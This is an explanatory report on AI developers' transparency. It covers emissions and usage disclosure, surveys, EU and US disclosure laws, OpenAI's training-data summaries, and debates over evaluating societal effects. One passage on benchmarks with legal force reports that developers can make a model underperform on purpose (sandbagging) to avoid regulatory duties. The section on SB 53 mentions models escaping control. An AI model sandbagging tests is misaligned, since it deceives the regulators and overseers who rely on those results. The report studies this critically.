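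Even a published figure can be hard to interpret. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions by the location-based method, which counts the emissions of the electricity grids that supplied the data centres. It also reported zero emissions by the market-based method, which gives Meta credit for the renewable electricity it buys. Both methods are recognised, but comparing Meta's zero with another company's location-based figure would be misleading. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also found that developers report environmental effects in different ways, and concluded that standards are crucial.

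In 2024, AI21 Labs put the energy it used for training at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, a fairly narrow range, but the emissions at anywhere from 2 to 300 tons. The low end is about 4 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is almost carbon-free electricity, and the high end is about 400 grams, which would require a grid that burns a good deal of fossil fuel. So the emissions depend far more on where the electricity came from than on how much the company used. A developer that rents its computers may not know the source of its electricity. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that some providers won't reveal even the postcode of a data centre.

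Some companies publish the footprint of an average prompt instead. Wan and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out training and can't be converted into a total without the number of prompts. Suppose a company reports 0.3 watt-hours per prompt. If its users send 100 million prompts a day, the service uses 30 megawatt-hours daily, and if they send two billion, it uses 600. Most companies do not say how much people use their models, so a low figure per prompt does not show whether the total is low.

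Developers used to report more about their models' environmental costs. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, the average score for this reporting was 2.25 out of 3 across the four models from the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 across the 11 models from the same quarter of 2025. Four models is a small sample and the mix of developers changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found that individual developers reported less over time. Difficulty measuring these costs is therefore probably not the main obstacle. An employee of one company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad.

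Some information comes out only after a model's release. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared about six to 18 months after the models. By then, a business that cared about emissions would already have chosen its model.

### More about usage than about harm

Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that drafted the template for disclosing data work, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to track how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It rated their progress between 2025 and 2026, separately for the organisations leading on each practice and for the rest.

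The leaders made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices: researching societal effects, reporting incidents and violations of their policies, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field made limited progress on reporting incidents. The summary rates the rest's progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so the leaders are ahead there, but it is unclear by how much.

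A company that runs its own chatbot can sort conversations by subject and publish the totals without exposing anyone's messages. Anthropic has released findings from a million consumer conversations and studied which work tasks people use Claude for. Partnership on AI thinks such information can directly inform public policy, and the pharmacy could use it too. If many people already ask a general chatbot about doses, the pharmacy knows that its customers may compare the assistant's answers with the chatbot's.

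Developers disclose much less about harm. Partnership on AI found that providers report AI-generated or uploaded images of child sexual abuse, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other misuse is. Companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on other safety problems.

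Estimating how often a product harms people requires both the number of harms and the number of uses. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice would be alarming if a service had answered 10,000 medical questions, but much less so if it had answered a billion. Better usage figures supply the number of uses, but the number of harms is still missing for most kinds of harm. A reader can therefore learn that millions of people ask a chatbot about their health without learning whether doing so is good for them. There are exceptions; for example, Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI has published considerably more than Anthropic about its models' effects on users' mental health.

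The same imbalance appears in what companies publish about work. Providers have warned of risks to entry-level jobs and of changes in the skills employers want, but Partnership on AI found that they had published no research on the abuse of workers or the sourcing of labour in their own supply chains. Warnings about entry-level jobs concern a whole economy and can even advertise the models' capabilities, while findings about suppliers would point to a problem that the company itself has to fix.

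These ratings are judgements about progress, not about how much is public, and a company can make significant progress from a very low starting point. In the Index a few months earlier, companies had earned only a quarter of the points for usage data. Partnership on AI also has AI companies among its members, so its praise is less convincing than its finding that they fail to report harm, which it has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

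### Who finds the information useful?

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in 27 countries: 250 who use generative AI, 94 who build models or products with it, and 56 who work on or advise on AI policy. Of the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the end-users.

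The three groups wanted much the same things, and each group's top two concerns were accuracy and the protection of personal data. They differed more in what information they thought was available. Smith and colleagues asked people whether the AI tool they used had each of 13 kinds of information, from source citations to independent audits. Among people who answered yes or no, end-users said yes 47% of the time on average, and builders 65%.

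Part of the difference is that builders are more likely to know about system cards. Only 29% of end-users had heard of or used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. End-users who knew about the cards also found them less useful, which is unsurprising given that some run to 200 pages. Publishing a document that long doesn't make it accessible to a customer who wants to know whether to trust an answer about her medication.

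The 73% and 68% are probably too high for builders and policymakers in general because of how Smith and colleagues recruited their participants. They found 290 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks. People who know a transparency researcher are more likely than most to have heard of a system card. The end-users came mainly from Prolific and the policymakers mainly from the networks, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about where most of the builders came from. If nearly all of the 110 were builders or policymakers, network recruits could make up over 70% of those two groups.

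Chance alone does not explain the 25-point gap between builders and end-users, because the margin of error for random samples of this size would be about 11 or 12 points. But these samples were not random, so the survey is better evidence that the gap exists than of how wide it is.

Smith and colleagues also gave each group a situation and asked people to choose the three kinds of information they would find most useful. In these situations, end-users had asked a chatbot about a four-hour headache, policymakers had asked one about transparency standards, and builders were choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot.

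| Among the three most useful | End-users | Policymakers | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources for the answer | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| Plain explanation | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| Limits on what to use it for | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Information on training data | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Benchmark comparisons | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Independent audits | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Reports on social and environmental impact | 4% | 11% | 10% |

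Benchmarks ranked low even among builders choosing a model, the decision benchmarks are supposed to help with. The wording may have contributed, because the builders' scenario stressed giving customers trustworthy answers, and several of the more popular options described features a team could pass on to customers. The low ranking makes sense for someone with a headache, who can check an answer using a link to a medical journal but not using an average score.

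Impact reports may still be useful even though only 4% of end-users chose them. People could pick only three items, and when they rated each kind of information separately, every group considered all 13 important. Policymakers rated information on social and ethical impact more highly than the other groups did. Many people also did not know whether such information existed. Of 400 people, 96 could not say whether their tool had reports on social and ethical impact, and 121 could not say whether there were independent audits, compared with between 10 and 35 for features that users see in the product.

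Most information of this kind reaches the public through someone else. Few patients read clinical trial results, but patients benefit because regulators and pharmacists read them. A report on a model's effects can likewise help people who never open it, if journalists, regulators or researchers can use it to put pressure on the developer. End-users therefore need both simple information when they use a model and detailed public records that specialists can examine for them. Companies that replaced system cards with a user-friendly label would provide only the simple information.

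### Why companies publish what they do

Companies tend to publish information when it helps them sell the model or protects them. Capability scores serve as advertising, and terms of use help a company defend itself in court. Half of the release reports covered sensitive content such as hate speech, and a university researcher told Reuel and colleagues that companies focus on toxic outputs because these fit how businesses already manage risks to their reputation. One company employee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

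The scores in the Index follow the same pattern. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers about 30, and the two that deal mainly with consumers about 22. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask questions, and it can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the answers. The pattern also fits the survey, in which builders were happier than end-users. It is only suggestive, though, because the Index covers just 13 companies and Amazon scored 39 despite its business customers.

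Commercial pressure does not fully determine what developers disclose. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM also published the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, which was about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. A company can therefore disclose all of this and stay in business. But frontier companies spend far more on their models and are competing over these details, so openness might harm them more than it harmed IBM.

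Companies keep quiet about training data because they fear lawsuits and copying. They have also given other reasons for not disclosing more, some better than others.

- **It does not apply to us.** One company declined to take part in the Index because it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, which is hard to square with the fact that the three highest scorers all do.
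- **We lack the staff or the methods.** One company told the Index that its team was too busy. People whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed also described a shortage of meaningful tests and the time it takes to design new ones. This is a good reason for weak reporting on privacy, where measurement is difficult. It is a poor one for leaving out wages, which a company or its supplier can look up.
- **It would hurt us.** Publishing risks can invite lawsuits or bad press. One employee said the political climate had led the company to play down bias. A company that reports a problem honestly may look worse than a competitor that never checked, so this reason is real, but it is also a reason not to leave the decision to each company.
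- **It would help attackers.** Detailed security information could do so. But eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the point in the Index, which suggests that a useful general description is possible.

The interviews provide limited evidence. Reuel and colleagues spoke to ten people, whom they found through their own contacts and those people's contacts. Their interview guide called for showing participants charts of the reporting gaps before asking them to explain the gaps. The participants' answers are plausible mainly because they match what companies publish.

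If this account of incentives is right, the pharmacy is more likely than most people to get answers. It can ask a developer about Swahili training data or data workers' pay before signing a contract, and a large enough chain might get a reply. Its customers have less bargaining power because they cannot easily refuse an assistant that the pharmacy has already installed. Novelists and data workers have the least because a developer does not lose a sale by ignoring their questions.

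## Which of the missing information does the law require?

A novelist or a data worker has little commercial leverage over a developer, but a law can require the developer to publish information. The European Union (EU) and California already have such laws, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws require some information about safety and training data, although much of it goes only to regulators. They require almost no information about data workers.

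| Law | Who has to disclose | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026, but models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 (catastrophic risks) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
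| California AB 2013 (training data) | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | None of its own | In force since January 2026, with a court challenge pending |
| New York RAISE Act (safety) | Large developers of the most advanced models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that part of the Act. They differ by audience:

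- **The regulator.** On request, a developer has to give the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, documentation of how it trained and tested the model. This includes evaluation results, the origin of the training data and the model's known or estimated energy use.
- **Business customers.** Companies that intend to build the model into their own products get enough information to understand its abilities and limits, subject to trade secrets.
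- **The public.** Anyone can read a summary of the training content, which the developer writes on the Commission's template.

Developers of free and open-source models have to publish the summary but can skip the other two, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. Amendments to the Act in 2026 left Article 53 unchanged.

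A developer can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signing the Code is voluntary, but using the template is mandatory. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories report to the AI Office on their riskiest models, but have to publish a summary of those reports only where the risks make it necessary.

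### California and New York

SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model, meaning one above the computing threshold, to publish some basic facts at release. The facts listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, include the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The pharmacy could therefore find out whether a developer claims its model supports Swahili, but not how often the model gets Swahili questions wrong.

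Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will get only an anonymised yearly overview, starting in 2027.

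SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If an assistant gave 10,000 customers the wrong dose one at a time, the law would not require anyone to report it.

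The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Only California's attorney general can seek the state penalty, and only from large developers.

AB 2013 covers many more developers because it has no minimum size. The current wording, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the data's sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce these duties through its general unfair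 competition law.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

### What the laws cover

| Information | For the public | Only for regulators or business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | No scores required | EU: evaluation results for the AI Office, and a description of abilities and limits for business customers |
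| Safety results | California: summaries of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments | EU: tests of models with systemic risk, and serious incidents. California: critical incidents, and risks from internal use |
| Data sourcing | EU: summary of training content. California: answers on 12 topics | EU: more detail on the origin and selection of the data |
| Labour conditions | Nothing on pay, hours or protections | Nothing on pay, hours or protections |
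| Societal effects | Almost nothing | EU: serious incidents and energy use |

The laws add the least new information about capabilities, because nearly every large developer already publishes scores voluntarily. But they do require information about data sourcing that most developers had kept to themselves. AB 2013 requires developers to describe the types of labels in their datasets, but not the workers who wrote them.

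Some rules about the effects of AI apply to organisations that use it instead of those that develop it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes US government rules that require federal agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. Private buyers have no such duty and may even agree not to check the AI they buy. The paper describes a law school whose draft licence for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed at the last minute.

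### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much a reader can learn from a completed EU template. OpenAI discloses that it trained the model on more than ten trillion tokens of text, some of it written by its earlier models. It also says it may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations, depending on users' settings. This is easy to miss because OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether it used interactions with the model, and "Yes" only to a second question about its other products.

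OpenAI's description of its data sources is much vaguer. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. OpenAI lists only categories, such as research repositories and government resources, and names no domains.

Developers also have to name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For text, OpenAI names only Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It says it also used public datasets of images, audio and video, but names none of them. Naming none could comply with the rule only if OpenAI used at least 34 datasets of each type, because 33 datasets of at most 3% each would add up to at most 99%. OpenAI doesn't say in the summary whether it used that many.

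A novelist could use the summary to check whether Common Crawl contains her website and to find the name of the crawler she would have to block. She would not learn whether OpenAI used her books, because the template doesn't require a list of works and the AI Office will not check individual works for her. For licensed data, developers need only say whether they have licences and for what types of content. OpenAI added a box marked "Other" instead of answering yes or no, and described its partnerships in general terms.

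A data worker would learn even less. OpenAI writes that it and its suppliers created data with "experienced professionals", but does not say how many, in which countries or at what pay. The template requires only a narrative description of such data.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, its statement under AB 2013, covers all of the company's systems together in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. It says data collection began in about 2018, whereas the EU summary gives a start date of March 2013 for crawled material. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to pages that someone else collected. Neither document explains the difference.

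Other developers may well copy this approach. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many had apparently been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would file. Anthropic's statement also drew criticism. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that a chatbot appears to have written it.

Researchers at AIAL, an AI accountability group in Dublin, have been grading the EU summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported 39 summaries found and 20 believed missing when enforcement began in August. Most of those assessed earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and 46 missing ones, so the missing share rose only slightly, from 34% to 37%. These counts are preliminary, and the researchers may have overlooked some summaries.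 The AI Office is reportedly investigating whether developers comply.

### Benchmarks with legal force

Benchmarks can help determine which legal duties apply to a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can use benchmarks to judge. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a developer can often tell how the law will classify a model before anyone tests it. Benchmarks matter most when a developer disputes this presumption, or when the Commission wants to classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

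Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues argue in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that people place too much trust in these tests. They work for the Commission's research centre and reviewed about 110 publications on the flaws of benchmarks, including poor documentation, leaked answers and weak construct validity. An error of a few points does little harm when an engineer is drawing up a shortlist, but near a legal threshold it could decide whether a developer has to report serious incidents.

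A threshold can also reverse a developer's incentives. Companies normally want high scores, but a company that hopes to avoid extra duties would benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

Their review cannot show how common these flaws are, because they deliberately collected criticism. Regulators also need a way to decide which models to examine. The computing power used to train a model is harder to manipulate than a test score, but it becomes a worse guide to ability as developers learn to train better models with less of it. A sensible compromise is to examine models with high benchmark scores more closely, without exempting a model just because it scores low.

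SB 53 sets no benchmark threshold. Large developers define their own danger levels and tests in their frameworks, and the state can fine them for breaking their own rules. This makes their promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to pausing a release at a specific test score takes a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer commitments avoids.

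### Challenges in court and in Congress

In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and xAI appealed. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of its arguments at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November, so xAI still has to comply.

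The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override some of them. Neither is a statute, and California's two laws remain in force.

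The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could have affected SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the ban did not cover training data. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

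### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Supporters argue that companies should not decide what the public learns about them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, argued this in support of California in the xAI case. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that not all developers were reporting consistently and in enough detail to protect the public. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies reveal least.

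Mandatory rules can also make disclosures comparable. Companies calculate emissions in different ways, and the AI Act allows the Commission to address this by setting common methods for measuring computing and energy use. The template for training data is less successful, because its middle size band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. One model in that band could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

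Opponents worry about cost, especially when states have different rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent requirements could burden smaller businesses most and drive some services out of a state (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

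The concern about small firms is easier to support. If a disclosure costs $200,000 to prepare, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion and 10% for one earning $2 million. Large companies can afford to comply, while smaller rivals struggle. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers from the most demanding duties, as SB 53 does, or by asking less of them, as the EU does by letting smaller companies list fewer domains.

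Security is a good reason to keep some details from the public, and SB 53 lets developers redact them. Developers must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders therefore have to trust the regulator to notice a bad test or an unjustified redaction.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. In its lawsuit, xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. California replies that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. If five paragraphs like OpenAI's are enough to comply, the law poses little threat to trade secrets but also does little for the public. The power to demand the names of particular datasets would make the law more useful,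 but it would also strengthen xAI's objection. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

Novelists need to know whether specific works are in the training data, but none of these laws guarantees them an answer. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that an OpenAI representative told Californian legislators in December 2025 that they should not require developers to give copyright holders this information.

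The objections are weakest for labour conditions. Publishing hourly pay by country would reveal little about how a developer trains its models and would not help an attacker. Collecting the figures through several layers of subcontractors would cost some money, but a law could start with the largest developers, as SB 53 did for safety.

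## Can evaluations be extended to cover societal effects?

Developers disclose little about how their models affect people and institutions, and the law hardly requires them to find out. Researchers disagree about whether evaluations could fill this gap. Some want to extend evaluations to users and whole societies. Others would leave model tests much as they are and add audits, usage studies and incident reports. Critics of scoring object that a score removes context and gives power to whoever designs the test. Narrow tests of severe hazards may also deserve priority, because developers can run them before release and act on the results.

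### Three layers of evaluation

The argument for widening evaluation comes from safety engineering. Engineers learned that checking each part of a complex system does not ensure that the whole is safe, because accidents also come from the way parts and people interact. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies this lesson to AI and proposes three layers of evaluation, each adding more context.

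| Layer | Methods | Who is best placed to do it | Example: false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, human marking, attacks on the model | The model's developer | How often the model states falsehoods |
| Human interaction | Experiments, user research, monitoring of use | The company that builds the product | Whether users believe them |
| Systemic impact | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside groups | Whether people lose trust in the news |

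Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. For example, they can study the economic effects of a similar technology before a new model exists. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of in October 2023, most were in the capability layer and 75% covered only text, though those counts are now three years old.

The framework also covers data work. Weidinger and colleagues list exploitative labour among the harms of AI and suggest surveying or interviewing the people who label data. Researchers would still need to find those people, which is hard when developers don't name their suppliers.

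*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying the upper layers through field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks under partly controlled conditions. Field testing is meant to measure second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using a system, as distinct from first-order effects, the system's immediate outputs. Evaluators randomly assign people to conditions, save the conversations, and ask participants what they did next. A field test of the pharmacy's assistant could follow 1,000 customers for a month to see whether they stop reading the leaflets. Developers would also find it hard to train a system for such a test, because they can't know in advance what thousands of people will type.

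Schwartz and colleagues concede that even results from thousands of people don't automatically support conclusions about democracy, the economy or culture. A month-long test with 1,000 pharmacy customers might show that people read fewer leaflets, but it wouldn't show what happens to a country's pharmacies once most people ask a chatbot first.

### What NIST's pilot found

NIST, the US standards agency, has tried a small version of this approach in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. According to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for riskier ones. For instance, keeping a plot secret stood in for protecting private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025).

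*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of three applications, each of which went through scripted prompts, attacks by red-teamers and use by ordinary people. The results come from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, far fewer than the thousands that *Reality Check* envisages. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not do its job properly. The overall score is the highest of the three.

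| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scores have no margins of error, and they cannot be used to rank the applications because the tasks differ. The TV guide scored better with scripted prompts than in ordinary use, while the meal planner scored much worse with scripted prompts.

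Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that trained annotators spotted, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. NIST's more detailed figures are evidence against the first being the main reason. Annotators also rated the ordinary conversations, giving them a risk score of 1.88 on basic functionality, compared with 9.00 for the scripted ones. The script is a more likely cause. It had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one was a request for them "the more raw, the better".

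The pilot did not measure second-order effects. After each task, field testers filled in a questionnaire that included how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Their answers could not show whether they cooked it, or whether anyone with an allergy became ill. ARIA is therefore decent evidence that different kinds of test can produce different results for the same product, but it provides very little evidence about whether such tests can measure effects on society.

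NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. A month earlier, it had released a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which organisations can use to design assessments around their own objectives. This should make the tests more relevant to the organisation, but they could easily miss effects on people outside it.

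### Audits, impact assessments and incident reports

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a model is safe for people in real conditions, and that governments also need tools such as incident reporting and monitoring after release.

The best argument for this view is that different questions need different kinds of access:

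- **An audit** can examine contracts, records and management as well as the model.
- **An impact assessment** makes an organisation write down what a system is for, whom it might harm and whether its data are suitable, ideally before it commits to using the system.
- **A usage study** shows what people really ask, which is often not what the designers expected.
- **An incident report** can reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for.

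Ho and colleagues list impact assessments and periodic audits, along with benchmarks, among the methods that regularly fail to answer the questions that matter when a system is in use. An impact assessment consists partly of predictions, so it is of little use if nobody checks them later. Even a pilot may produce no evidence. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law firm that tried an AI legal assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made lawyers more productive.

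One proposal is to combine pilots and randomised trials with continuous measurement of performance. Its proponents argue that US law on how federal agencies measure their programmes and buy products already authorises this. The harder problems are paying for the work and keeping the evaluators independent.

Much of the disagreement over whether to widen evaluations or supplement them is about what "evaluation" means. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the word broadly enough to include studies of users and labour markets. The wording still matters in a contract or a law, because a company that has promised only "an evaluation" can meet that promise by running a benchmark. A buyer who wants to know whether a product helps people should specify which outcome must be measured and by when.

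### Who decides what a score means?

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) make a more basic objection in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. A technical standard gets its authority from agreement among experts in the subject, usually reached through a recognised body. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and governments now talk about AI evaluations as if they had the same authority, although the companies selling AI design and promote many of the tests. Decisions then move from regulators to evaluations, and from experts in fields such as civil rights or consumer protection to experts in AI.

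One of their examples is a safety leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where visitors could tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". Such labels can hide a lot, because they present each as a single quantity that a program could measure.

ARIA's scores illustrate the problem too. The meal planner's overall risk is 6.30 because the researchers used the highest of its three results, but the average would be 4.16. Which is right depends on whether one bad result should outweigh two better ones, and that is a judgement about risk. Greenberg and colleagues publish the results used to calculate each overall score, so readers who disagree can recalculate it.

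Supporters of wider evaluation accept part of the criticism. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluation is never neutral, and that legitimate and inclusive processes should determine what counts as safe enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators could require public participation in designing tests. But participation addresses Abdu and Jacobs's criticism only if the participants can change the result. A developer that consults 50 community groups and then picks the threshold itself still decides what counts as safe enough.

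However, getting rid of scores would not automatically give that power to anyone else. A claimants' group can dispute a published error rate of 8%, for example by checking the cases, but it can do much less with a supplier's assurance that its product works well. A better remedy is for people who know the subject to decide what counts as a right answer and which mistakes are tolerable, while AI specialists run the test.

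### Putting severe hazards first

It would be too dangerous to wait for a field study to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Testers can check for that ability before release, and the developer can decide in advance what to do if the model has it. Most effects on schools or workplaces, by contrast, appear slowly, and people can often correct them. If testers have only two weeks before a release, they should arguably spend them testing for irreversible harms.

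OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and California's SB 53 both reflect this reasoning, since they concentrate on severe risks and tie tests to commitments. Manheim's point that results should be able to change decisions supports part of the reasoning, but he also values social impact studies, economic modelling and audits, so he is not arguing that narrow tests should take priority.

There are three good replies. First, small harms can add up to a severe one, which a rule that counts only large single incidents will miss. Second, severe hazards also depend on context. Weidinger and colleagues would test whether a model can produce dangerous biological information, how easily a malicious person could use it, and how the resulting danger could spread. Third, evaluations may influence decisions less than they appear to. People interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluations did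 not always change companies' practices or release decisions, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after announcing that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk.

Urgency is a convincing reason to run some tests first, but it is no reason to skip the slower studies afterwards, especially since the people who carry those out would usually not be the ones running the urgent tests.

### An example: advice on welfare benefits

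Suppose a city's welfare office wants to offer a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim. The office could collect evidence at three stages.

| Stage | What to measure | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Right answers on 600 realistic cases, by language and type of benefit, and whether attackers can obtain other people's details | Benefits advisers write the cases, and an outside tester runs them |
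| Randomised pilot | Whether people offered the chatbot receive more of the money they are entitled to, and who gives up | The welfare office, with university researchers |
| After launch | Unclaimed benefits, refused claims, appeals, complaints and helpline waiting times | The office, the city's auditor and claimants' groups, with usage data from the supplier |

Suppose the chatbot gets 92% of the cases right in testing before release. The 8% of wrong answers include two kinds of mistake. If the chatbot wrongly tells a man that he qualifies, he applies, and the office has a record of the refusal. If it wrongly tells him that he doesn't qualify, he may never apply, and there is no record. Complaints and incident reports would therefore mostly miss the second mistake, which could cost him thousands of dollars. The advisers can catch it by including enough cases where the right answer is "yes",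 and the office should report the two error rates separately.

**The pilot.** The office picks people who appear from its records to be eligible for a benefit they don't receive. It offers a random half of them the chatbot as well as the usual helpline, and gives the other half only the helpline. Suppose 60% of the helpline group would receive the benefit within six months, and the office wants to be able to detect a rise to 64%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

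n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 2,300 people per group. But if only 40% of the people offered the chatbot use it, a four-point gain among users becomes a 1.6-point gain across the group, and the office needs about 14,600 people per group. A small city may not have that many eligible people, so it would have to join with other cities or accept that it can detect only large effects.

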